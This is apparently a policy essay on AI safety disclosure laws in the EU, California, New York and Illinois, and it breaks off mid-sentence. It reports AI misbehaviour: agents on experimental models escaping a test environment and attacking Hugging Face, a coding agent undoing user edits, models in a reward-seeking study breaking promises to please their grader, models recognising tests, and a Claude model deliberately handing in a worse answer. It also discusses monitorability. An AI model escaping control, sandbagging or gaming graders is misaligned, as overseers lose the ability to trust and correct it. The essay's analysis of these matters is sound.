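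Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies most of SB 53 and omits the duty to keep repeatable test records. That duty would have been the clearest method disclosure requirement in any of the three state laws, although it covered only how developers test their models, not how they build mitigations.

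New York's law still differs from California's. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, and incident reports are due within 72 hours. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office can write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, so it could ask for more about mitigations without new legislation.

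### Auditors in Illinois

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law requires a framework covering the same topics as California's, and describes them in nearly the same words. The important addition is an annual independent audit, starting in 2028.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, gives the auditor access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not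 depend on the result. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

This gives the auditor more independence than Boeing's delegates had, though the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The audit checks only whether companies comply with their own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). If a framework promises a new test after every change to a classifier, the auditor should catch a missing one, but a developer that promises only a weak test could run it every time and pass. *Show Your Work* adds that New York dropped a similar audit requirement after heavy industry involvement in the negotiations.

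### Secrecy and penalties

| Duty | Level of disclosure | Who receives it | What the developer may withhold | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Method and result | AI Office, on request | No general right to redact | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Model Report, for those who sign the Code | Result, argument and method | AI Office; the public may get a summary | From the summary only: sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken a mitigation | As above, if the provider breaches the Act |
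| California framework | Statement or method, depending on the detail | Public | Whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws | $1 million per violation |
| California transparency report | Statement and summarised results | Public | As for the framework | $1 million per violation |
| California summaries of risk from internal use | Summarised results | Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months | The office keeps them confidential | $1 million per violation |
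| New York framework | Method, "in detail" | Public | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois framework | Statement or method, depending on the detail | Public | As in California | As in New York |
| Illinois audit report | An outsider's findings on compliance | Public and state officials | As in California | As in New York |

The states allow redaction on broad grounds, since a developer could plausibly treat almost any useful detail about a classifier as a trade secret or as information that would help attackers. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years, but SB 53 does not expressly entitle any official to see it. Illinois's engrossed bill allows redactions even in the copy of the audit report that state officials can request.

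American fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of a developer large enough to face one. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million. New York originally capped fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

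### Federal proposals

The federal government has asked for voluntary cooperation so far. Roll Call (2026) reports that in the days before 4 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. An earlier order told agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) names the New York and California laws as likely targets.

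Congress is considering compulsory rules for AI developers. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Department of Commerce and allow the secretary of commerce to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override new state laws on matters such as outside audits and incident reporting.

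### What "describe" requires

Suppose a developer's framework contains this sentence: "When our assessments show that a model could cause catastrophic harm, we apply safeguards proportionate to the risk." The sentence arguably describes how the developer approaches mitigations, which is what SB 53 requires. But it would fit any developer, and such generic wording was one of the signs of box-ticking in offshore and military safety cases.

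A prosecutor could argue that the sentence is not enough. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and a protocol normally has steps. The legislature also found that some developers' voluntary reporting was not "consistent and sufficient", so a law that accepted the same reporting would make little sense. The developer could reply that the legislature chose the loose verb "approaches", set no minimum level of detail and provided no form to fill in. Both readings are reasonable. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make.

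New York's phrase "in detail" makes a one-sentence answer harder to justify. A developer that operates in both states will probably prefer to write a single framework, so in practice developers may follow New York's standard in California too. Nobody will know how much detail New York requires until its new office issues regulations or a case reaches court.

Even a detailed framework may leave out how a particular mitigation was built, because it describes the company's general practice for all its frontier models. The transparency report covers one model, but it needs only summaries. The developer of the hypothetical classifier could publish both documents and, on a fair reading, comply with all three state laws without mentioning the classifier's 60,000 training examples.

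The laws are also unclear about changes to mitigations. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and its own framework explains how it decides what counts as substantial. Loosening a separate classifier may not count as modifying the model. If the developer kept citing the 98.5 per cent figure after June, the ban on misleading statements might apply, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

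John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The speed of change is a good reason not to list required safeguards in a statute, but a weaker reason to leave "describe" undefined, since a duty to give the date of a test and the version tested would not become outdated when the safeguards changed.

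### Whether it pays to be vague

All three states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. The threat of a fine makes the framework enforceable, but it also makes precise promises riskier for the developer than vague ones.

Suppose one developer promises to repeat its 10,000-request test whenever it changes a classifier's threshold, while another promises to retest "as appropriate". Each changes the threshold 12 times a year and forgets one retest in 20. If the lapses are independent, the first developer has a 46 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of breaching its framework at least once a year. The second developer misses retests just as often, but has probably not broken any commitment that a court could identify.

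The ban on misleading statements also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a vague statement is harder to prove false. The Illinois audit does the same to the extent that it compares a company's conduct with its own promises. Offshore inspectors had the same problem with vague performance standards.

A developer that regrets a precise promise can also change it, but must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The text does not make clear whether the old promise or the new one binds the developer before publication. Having to justify the change in public may still deter a developer from weakening its framework, but only if the original was specific enough for readers to notice the difference.

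Developers do have some reasons to be precise. Failing to publish a "compliant document" is itself a violation, so a framework that describes nothing could be as costly as a broken promise. With fines this low, a company may care more about customers and critics, who can see when a rival's framework is more informative. The Illinois auditor must also judge compliance with the law's whole section on frameworks, including the duty to describe the ten topics. An auditor could therefore report that a framework is too vague to comply, though auditors who depend on developers for work may be reluctant to.

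Vagueness is less useful to providers under EU law. A provider can write its Framework loosely, but the AI Office can then ask a specific question about one of its models, and an incomplete answer can lead to a fine. How often this happens depends on how many staff the office has to read the documents and think of questions.

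## What AI developers' disclosures show so far

AI developers have already published a fair amount about their mitigations, mostly in "system cards", documents that describe a new model's tests and safeguards. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see California's SB 53 partly as a way to produce evidence for later laws. That will work only if outsiders can learn from what developers publish.

### How much developers say about particular mitigations

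Codex, OpenAI's AI coding agent, can edit and delete a user's files. A vague instruction such as "clean the folder" can lead it to destroy work the user wanted to keep. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made while the model was working. OpenAI therefore trained the new model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not undoing them. The company also added instructions that prompt the model to check with the real user, and built a new test of whether the training had worked.

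Here OpenAI disclosed its method as well as its result. Another developer could copy the idea, but would have to work out for itself how much of this training to do. OpenAI did not explain why the remaining risk was acceptable, though a safety case is hardly necessary when the harm is the loss of an afternoon's work.

OpenAI was vaguer at first about the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, a model with much stronger hacking abilities. Before the launch in September 2026, OpenAI said it had strengthened the safeguards with more training to refuse harmful requests, extra protection against misuse, and monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity. It gave no figures, so this was statement disclosure, but it promised more detail at launch.

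The later documents contained more. Nearly 30 pages of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concern "monitorability", or how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was less monitorable than its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and said that it now monitored Astra for misbehaviour whenever outside customers used the model with tools. According to OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks.

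The last figure would overstate the drop in misbehaviour if the monitor caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. For example, if Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught 80, while Astra misbehaved in 80 and the monitor caught 40, Astra would receive half as many flags despite misbehaving only a fifth less often. These numbers are invented, and lower monitorability may not have affected this simulation. A reader would need the monitor's detection rate for each model on these tasks to rule it out.

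Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 is closer to argument disclosure. Its section on the risk of AI automating AI research draws partly on internal monitoring for signs that this is speeding up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed the section and found that it relied substantially on non-public evidence, including that monitoring. METR received answers to more than two dozen questions and a draft of an internal review. Readers without that access could follow the argument but could not check much of the evidence.

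Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern, especially for anyone who worries about the pace of AI. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

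xAI, the developer of the Grok models, took a simpler approach and set a number. Under its August 2025 framework, it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. This is a performance-based rule that a company wrote for itself, and anyone can compare a published score with it. It does not tell the reader how xAI makes its models more honest.

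Developers sometimes disclose more about their tests than about their mitigations. GPT-5.2-Thinking refused about 30 per cent of the questions in one of OpenAI's biology tests, which made it look less capable than it was. OpenAI disclosed this in the GPT-5.3-Codex card and said that it counts refusals as correct answers when deciding whether a model has become dangerous. A model that refuses 30 questions out of 100 and answers 35 correctly scores 65 per cent when refusals count as correct, rather than 35 per cent.

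Such detail is unusual, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper says public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its results apply more widely, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news. Brundage works at an institute that promotes independent audits, so he has some interest in finding public documents inadequate. But the paper's many other contributors include people from universities and several research groups, and METR's experience with Anthropic supports its claim.

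Nobody yet knows whether safety frameworks reduce risk. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Gallagher cites, 12 companies had published or updated a framework in 2025, but the frameworks' effectiveness was uncertain and outside assessments of compliance were still limited.

### Broken promises and box-ticking

Much of the evidence about non-compliance comes from the Midas Project, a watchdog that compares companies' conduct with their own safety policies. Gallagher, who writes for the group, describes the first three cases in this table. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the fourth.

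| Company and date | Its own rule | What it allegedly did | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | No deployment above 50% lying on MASK | Released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later, with a score of 71.9% | The limit did not apply to a model for coding |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models with high hacking ability | Released GPT-5.3-Codex without them | The wording was "ambiguous", and the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods |
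| Google, February 2026 | New evaluations after a material increase in performance | Released a much stronger "Deep Think" mode without publishing any | The evaluations of the older model applied, and further tests had shown that it was safe |
| OpenAI, June to September 2026 | A risk tier for each new model in four categories | Published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra | It is "confident" that it complies with SB 53 |

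The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 in both cases. It chooses which companies to investigate and which of their promises to check, so its findings do not show how often developers keep their promises.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why vague wording can benefit a developer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI thought the Midas Project had misread the company's framework, though OpenAI agreed that the wording was unclear. Gallagher adds that OpenAI has no robust way to test whether a model can work alone for long periods, the condition that OpenAI says triggers the safeguards. Two outside commentators found the original wording clear. No independent body could settle the question before OpenAI released the model.

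OpenAI's missing risk tiers are easier to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53, and promised to place each new model in a tier from one to three for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The system cards for its next models did not mention the tiers. OpenAI had assessed those models under its older Preparedness Framework and gave one of them, Astra, that framework's highest rating for hacking risk, so it was not hiding bad results in general. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no category for loss of control. SB 53 also requires OpenAI to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, so assigning the tiers privately may not be enough.

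Anthropic also has two frameworks. According to Gallagher, the one it wrote for SB 53 defines risk tiers but attaches no binding mitigations to them, while its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. This is consistent with the incentive to be vague, but it does not prove that Anthropic wrote the SB 53 framework with fines in mind. OpenAI's trouble over its risk tiers gives other companies another reason to promise less.

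Precise voluntary promises can also distort a company's judgement. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, as saying that it created an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Under the policy, finding such an ability could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors continued. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

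Other signs of box-ticking are weaker. xAI published its full framework six months after its own deadline. Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own system documentation a week after the upgraded Deep Think. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the upgrade. If so, Google spent seven days citing an evaluation of a different model from the one in use. Repeated text is weak evidence of box-ticking. OpenAI used the same paragraph about monitoring in Astra's system card and in a separate safety overview, which is reasonable because the overview summarises the card.

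Missing results need not be suspicious if the company explains them. OpenAI disclosed that technical problems had prevented it from running six of the 40 challenges in one hacking test of GPT-5.3-Codex. The model scored 90 per cent on the other 34. Depending on the missing six, the full score could have been anywhere from about 77 to 92 per cent. OpenAI was already treating the model as highly capable, so the missing results did not affect its safeguards.

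There is also evidence that internal safety standards can affect a developer's release decisions. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the release of a new Astra model in late September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised limits. OpenAI would have been unlikely to give up the release if it treated its tests as a formality.

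### Experimental models inside the company

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

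Critics soon argued that the model had crossed one of OpenAI's own thresholds. Fortune (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought the model appeared to meet the Preparedness Framework's definition of "critical" hacking ability. The framework requires safeguards to be in place before OpenAI continues developing such a model.

Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the attorney general sued OpenAI in November under unfair competition and public nuisance law, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and endangering the public. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and deliberately left out safeguards while training and experimenting with its models. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered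 subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

Four campaign groups had already sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX over similar incidents, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Both suits are only weeks old, and their allegations are unproven.

Before the state sued, OpenAI wrote that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, based on later testing. That may be true, but the attorney general's complaint concerns experimental models without those safeguards. A system card that accurately describes the version customers use may therefore reveal little about the version that caused the damage. Boeing's analysis of MCAS had a similar gap because it covered an outdated version.

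### Gaming by the developer and by the model

After the dispute over its coding model, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent on MASK, just under the company's 50 per cent limit. The model may have become more honest, or xAI may have trained it on similar questions. The score may also be due to chance, which can easily move a result by one or two points on a test with 1,000 questions, so the model's true rate could well be above 50 per cent.

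Readers cannot settle this from the score. It would help to know whether xAI used similar questions in training and how many versions it tested before choosing one to release. A developer that wanted to game its own limit would be reluctant to disclose this, but it would then have to refuse or lie, as Volkswagen did.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise the emissions test, but an AI model can learn something similar without anyone intending it. Developers train models partly through reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do whatever the grader rewards instead of what the developer wants. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

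In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

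| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both versions broke the promise more often when the grader, rather than the leaders, supposedly wanted the task finished, and the difference was much larger in the later version. If the models had simply followed the leaders' supposed wishes, the pattern would have been reversed.

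These versions of o3 had no safety training, and the task forced a choice that may be rare in ordinary use. The trend also appeared on only some tasks. The study is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, but it does not show how often released models behave this way.

Worryingly for disclosure, a model that seeks its grader's approval may score very well on safety tests. Højmark and colleagues also found that models sometimes recognised questions about graders as a test and gave the answer that looked best. OpenAI acknowledges that such awareness limits what its evaluations of Astra show. Højmark and colleagues cite a system card in which Anthropic reported that a Claude model had deliberately handed in a worse answer because a perfect one might look suspicious. Anthropic had little to gain from publishing this, so the disclosure is some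 evidence of candour.

Even if a developer does not know that its model has a particular habit, it can disclose what its graders rewarded, whether the training tasks resembled the safety tests, and whether it ran an experiment like this one. Readers could then decide how much weight to give a good score on those tests.

### What has already become outdated

The state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations may already exclude most of Anthropic's new models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

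The legal total includes later training such as reinforcement learning, so a figure for the initial stage alone would not settle whether these models meet the states' definition. According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes later training. If so, the models seem to fall outside the definition, and Anthropic does not have to publish transparency reports for them.

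If Anthropic built a new model from an earlier one, the legal total should include the earlier model's training, but Anthropic's figure may leave it out. Kaplan also wrote "most", which allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the forum post, thinks Anthropic's largest models probably used more than 10²⁶ operations. One such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer, and the company would still need a framework if its revenue were high enough.

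The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover more of these models, but attempts to lower the American threshold face opposition. On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ would burden smaller companies, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks said leading models used about 10²⁷ operations. Four days later Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's new models had used less than a tenth of that amount.

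Other measures can go wrong in the same way. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. But Kaplan's figures, as Faisal reports them, show how reinforcement learning has weakened the link:

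| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A rule that prohibited any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. It would also have encouraged developers to do less initial training and more reinforcement learning, the stage that made o3 more responsive to its grader. Pachocki proposed combining loss with other measurements, which would reduce this problem.

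Tests of hacking ability have become outdated even faster. OpenAI introduced a new one in April 2025, revised another in July, and expanded the first in August, November and the following February. In April 2026 a model beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. Less than eight months later, on 1 December, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every completed run. The models faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

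A regulator could not solve this by asking better-informed people to choose the test. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that models' abilities in AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) agrees with Anthropic's decision to release that model but thinks the process behind such decisions is breaking down.

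Research on mitigations also changes direction. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, announced that it was moving away from trying to explain them fully and would concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months, such as translating a model's internal activity into text. A law requiring developers to pursue a full explanation would now hold the team to a goal it no longer puts first. Requiring the newer tools would also be premature, since the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

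### Where the comparison with older industries breaks down

Researchers who studied compulsory reporting could compare thousands of factories and water systems, but only 12 AI companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. If three of them had a serious incident one year and two the next, nobody could tell whether a disclosure law had helped. The largest developers also sell their models almost everywhere, so there may be no comparable group that the law doesn't cover.

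AI products also change much faster. OpenAI released system cards for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, then released the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November. At that pace, it would publish about 40 cards in the five years that can pass between reviews of an offshore safety case. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI company could become misleading within days or weeks. The GPT-6.2 card has a change log. If such logs also covered safeguards, readers could see which results were out of date.

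Offshore and aviation regulators can compare a company's work with accepted practice, but AI has few methods that experts accept. Even the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how to measure the progress they want to slow. Officials will therefore often lack a settled standard for judging an AI safeguard from its description. They can still easily spot some faults, such as a missing risk tier or a test of the wrong version, but they will need more expertise to decide whether an unfamiliar method is good enough.

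AI regulators have one advantage over HSE, which had to send inspectors offshore to test equipment. Officials can test an AI model from an office, and GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the UK institute's hardest network had a median cost of $168. Officials could repeat such tests after every release, though they would have to allow for the possibility that the model detects them.

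## Whether the law should require a description of how mitigations were built

None of the American state laws clearly requires a developer to describe how it built a particular mitigation, and the EU requires such a description mainly for its own officials. People who want more disclosure argue that officials need the description even if they can test a model from an office, because test results leave too much out. Most objections concern who would read the description and what they could do with it.

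### What a description adds to test results

For the worst harms, no practical test can show that the risk is low enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case for an imaginary model. Its developer has to show that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. By the 3/n limit, it would take 30 million years of use without such an event to support that figure from the model's record alone.

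The developer therefore needs other evidence, and its own engineering decisions are an obvious source. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares AI with aerospace, where people trust a system because of the decisions engineers made during its development to reduce the chance of harm. Testing what happens when a bird hits the system is only one step in the argument for trusting it.

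A sceptic can fairly reply that AI developers, unlike aerospace engineers, often don't know which decisions make their product safer. A description can still expose a weakness, such as the hypothetical classifier's English-only training examples.

Descriptions from several developers also let a regulator compare them. If four companies retest a safeguard after every change and a fifth does not, the regulator can ask the fifth why, even if nobody knows how often retesting is enough. The companies could not make this comparison themselves, because each sees only its own records. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows how such a comparison might work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public report about all four, and the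 companies approved which non-public facts the public report could include.

Requiring a description also makes undeclared changes easier to prove, as it did when EPA compared Fiat Chrysler's engine software with the company's application. But someone has to examine the actual system to make that comparison.

Researchers would also like to know which safety methods companies use, so that they can compare the methods with later failures. They cannot do this if the descriptions are confidential. The regulator could publish totals, but with only five developers, rivals would soon work out which one had dropped a technique. Publishing the details two years late might be a better compromise, since old methods are less useful to competitors and researchers could still compare them with the record of incidents.

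### Secrets, attackers and cost

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of it would help malicious actors, and some, such as information about training, is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, and add that the public would need experts to interpret them anyway.

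The usual way to protect the description from competitors is to show it only to the regulator, as offshore companies do with their safety cases. But an archive of every leading developer's methods would be a very attractive target for hackers, and AI models can now break into hardened networks for a few hundred dollars. Officials could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive parts at the developer's offices, much as Illinois lets developers require their auditors to do.

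A description would help attackers more if the safeguard is hard to beat without one. Suppose an attacker has ten ideas for getting past the invented classifier, only one of them works, and each takes four hours to try. Trying them in random order takes 22 hours on average. An attacker who has read about the English-only training data will start with another language and may finish in four. Secrecy would therefore delay the attacker by about 18 hours, which is not much. For a safeguard that takes skilled people months to beat, the delay could be months. The developer could also fix the weakness before disclosing it, and a disclosure deadline might encourage it to do so sooner.

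Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. In an invented example, a developer releases eight models a year, and ten engineers, at $1 million each per year, spend a month describing the mitigations for each model. The developer would spend about $6.7 million a year, which is 1.3 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that the main American duties cover and 0.03 per cent for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The engineers' time may matter more than the money, because the people who can write an accurate description would otherwise be improving the safeguard. They will lose less time if they keep the record as they work. Keeping it can also reveal that a developer doesn't know which version it tested, which is a problem worth finding.

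Critics also expect developers to converge on whatever the template lists, as companies did in their wording after the SEC issued guidance on cyber risk. This could be dangerous for AI safeguards, because if every developer builds the same type of classifier, a trick that beats one will often beat the others. Developers already copy one another without a template, since they publish papers and hire one another's staff, and an open-ended question would add less pressure to converge than a checklist.

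### Whether anyone could judge the answers

The most serious practical objection is that regulators may not understand what they receive. Buhl and colleagues say the main obstacles to using safety cases for AI include limited capacity to review them and a lack of settled methods for writing them.

Governments also have to compete with developers for the few people who could do the reviewing. One person who worked on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and a third has joined OpenAI.

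Outside experts can find faults when they get the chance. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's argument about automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version, and said it would review the report again if the changes differed materially from what it expected. Many offshore issue notes achieved less than this, though the change was to a document rather than a safeguard.

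A regulator without such experts could still check dates and versions and look for missing sections. It would be slower to notice that a well-documented safeguard was a bad idea. A long file can make this worse, because officials may mistake its length and fluency for quality.

### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses how specific an AI law should be. A principle might require only that advanced AI systems be safe and secure, while a rule might specify the exact protocol for testing dangerous abilities. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking.

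Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, while regulators and third parties closely watch how developers comply. They think governments should meanwhile urgently build their expertise, and that the law should probably become more rule-based over time. Their recommendation depends on seven assumptions, and they say that people who reject these might reasonably prefer more rules.

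| Assumption in 2024 | How well it holds in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change fast | Still true. AI agents have attacked another company's systems, and tests of hacking ability keep falling behind |
| Many safety practices are at an early stage | Partly true. Developers routinely test and monitor models, but newer methods are still unreliable |
| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Mostly true, though outside groups now contribute more |
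| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Still true, judging by the disputes over their commitments, though OpenAI did drop a release that fell short |
| Regulators lack expertise and access to information | Less true of access, since the EU can now demand documents. Expertise is still scarce |
| Regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules | Plausible, but the EU has had its enforcement powers for only four months |
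| Developers can cope with uncertainty about the law | True of the largest. A new company may find vague duties harder |

Most of the assumptions have held up, so this is still a good argument against telling developers which safeguards to build. But it gives little reason not to ask them fixed questions, such as which version they tested, because an official can write these without knowing which safeguard is best. Schuett and colleagues themselves accept that some requirements could already be written as rules.

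The American states have so far followed only part of Schuett and colleagues' advice. They imposed broad duties before building most of the oversight recommended alongside them.

### Safety cases that begin too late

The safety case that Buhl and colleagues propose has four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence, and the scope within which the case holds. The scope includes the training process, the safeguards, and the assumptions. In their sketch, some of the assumptions expire. The developer allows for one year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for a limited amount of further training. Once the model exceeds these allowances, the developer must write a new case.

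An expiry condition of this kind would have helped with the invented classifier. If the safety case had been valid only for the threshold used in the test, the June change would have ended it, whether or not anyone thought the change was important.

Buhl and colleagues want a safety case to argue for an outcome, that the system is safe enough, and not just list the good practices its developer followed. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York, where some of the older safety case methods originated, think researchers have adopted the name without adopting enough of the practice. In their view, most proposed AI safety cases amount to saying that the developer tested the finished model and found nothing wrong.

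Developers traditionally start a safety case before the system exists and maintain it until the system is retired. For an AI model, the case might record whether the developer changed the training to limit what the model knows about weapons, and whether managers considered the risks of a design that would make the model's reasoning harder to read. Feakins and colleagues warn that without such a record, the case can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. They also object to a proposal to turn successful arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case should change with its system.

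This is partly a dispute over terminology. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that a few AI researchers have begun to discuss development, but their main point is a good argument for disclosing methods, because a test of the finished model cannot show which precautions its developer considered and rejected.

A developer could answer that nobody knows how much most of these decisions reduce risk, so describing them would make the disclosure longer without providing more assurance. This objection is stronger for some decisions than for others. A company that removes papers on nerve agents from its training data can train a small model with and without the papers and report the difference. The effect of a meeting where staff urged caution would be much harder to measure.

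### How much detail, and who checks it

Coglianese and Crum doubt that any fixed requirement can keep up with general-purpose AI. A ban on using race as a variable, for example, may not prevent discrimination, because a model can infer race from postcodes. They doubt uniform tests for similar reasons, though they would still expect an AI braking system to pass the ordinary test for brakes. They would instead require people to oversee AI at every stage, from training onwards, which they compare to holding a dog's leash. An official checking whether people had overseen the AI would need some record of what the company had done.

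In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in November 2025 that California's law lacked four things:

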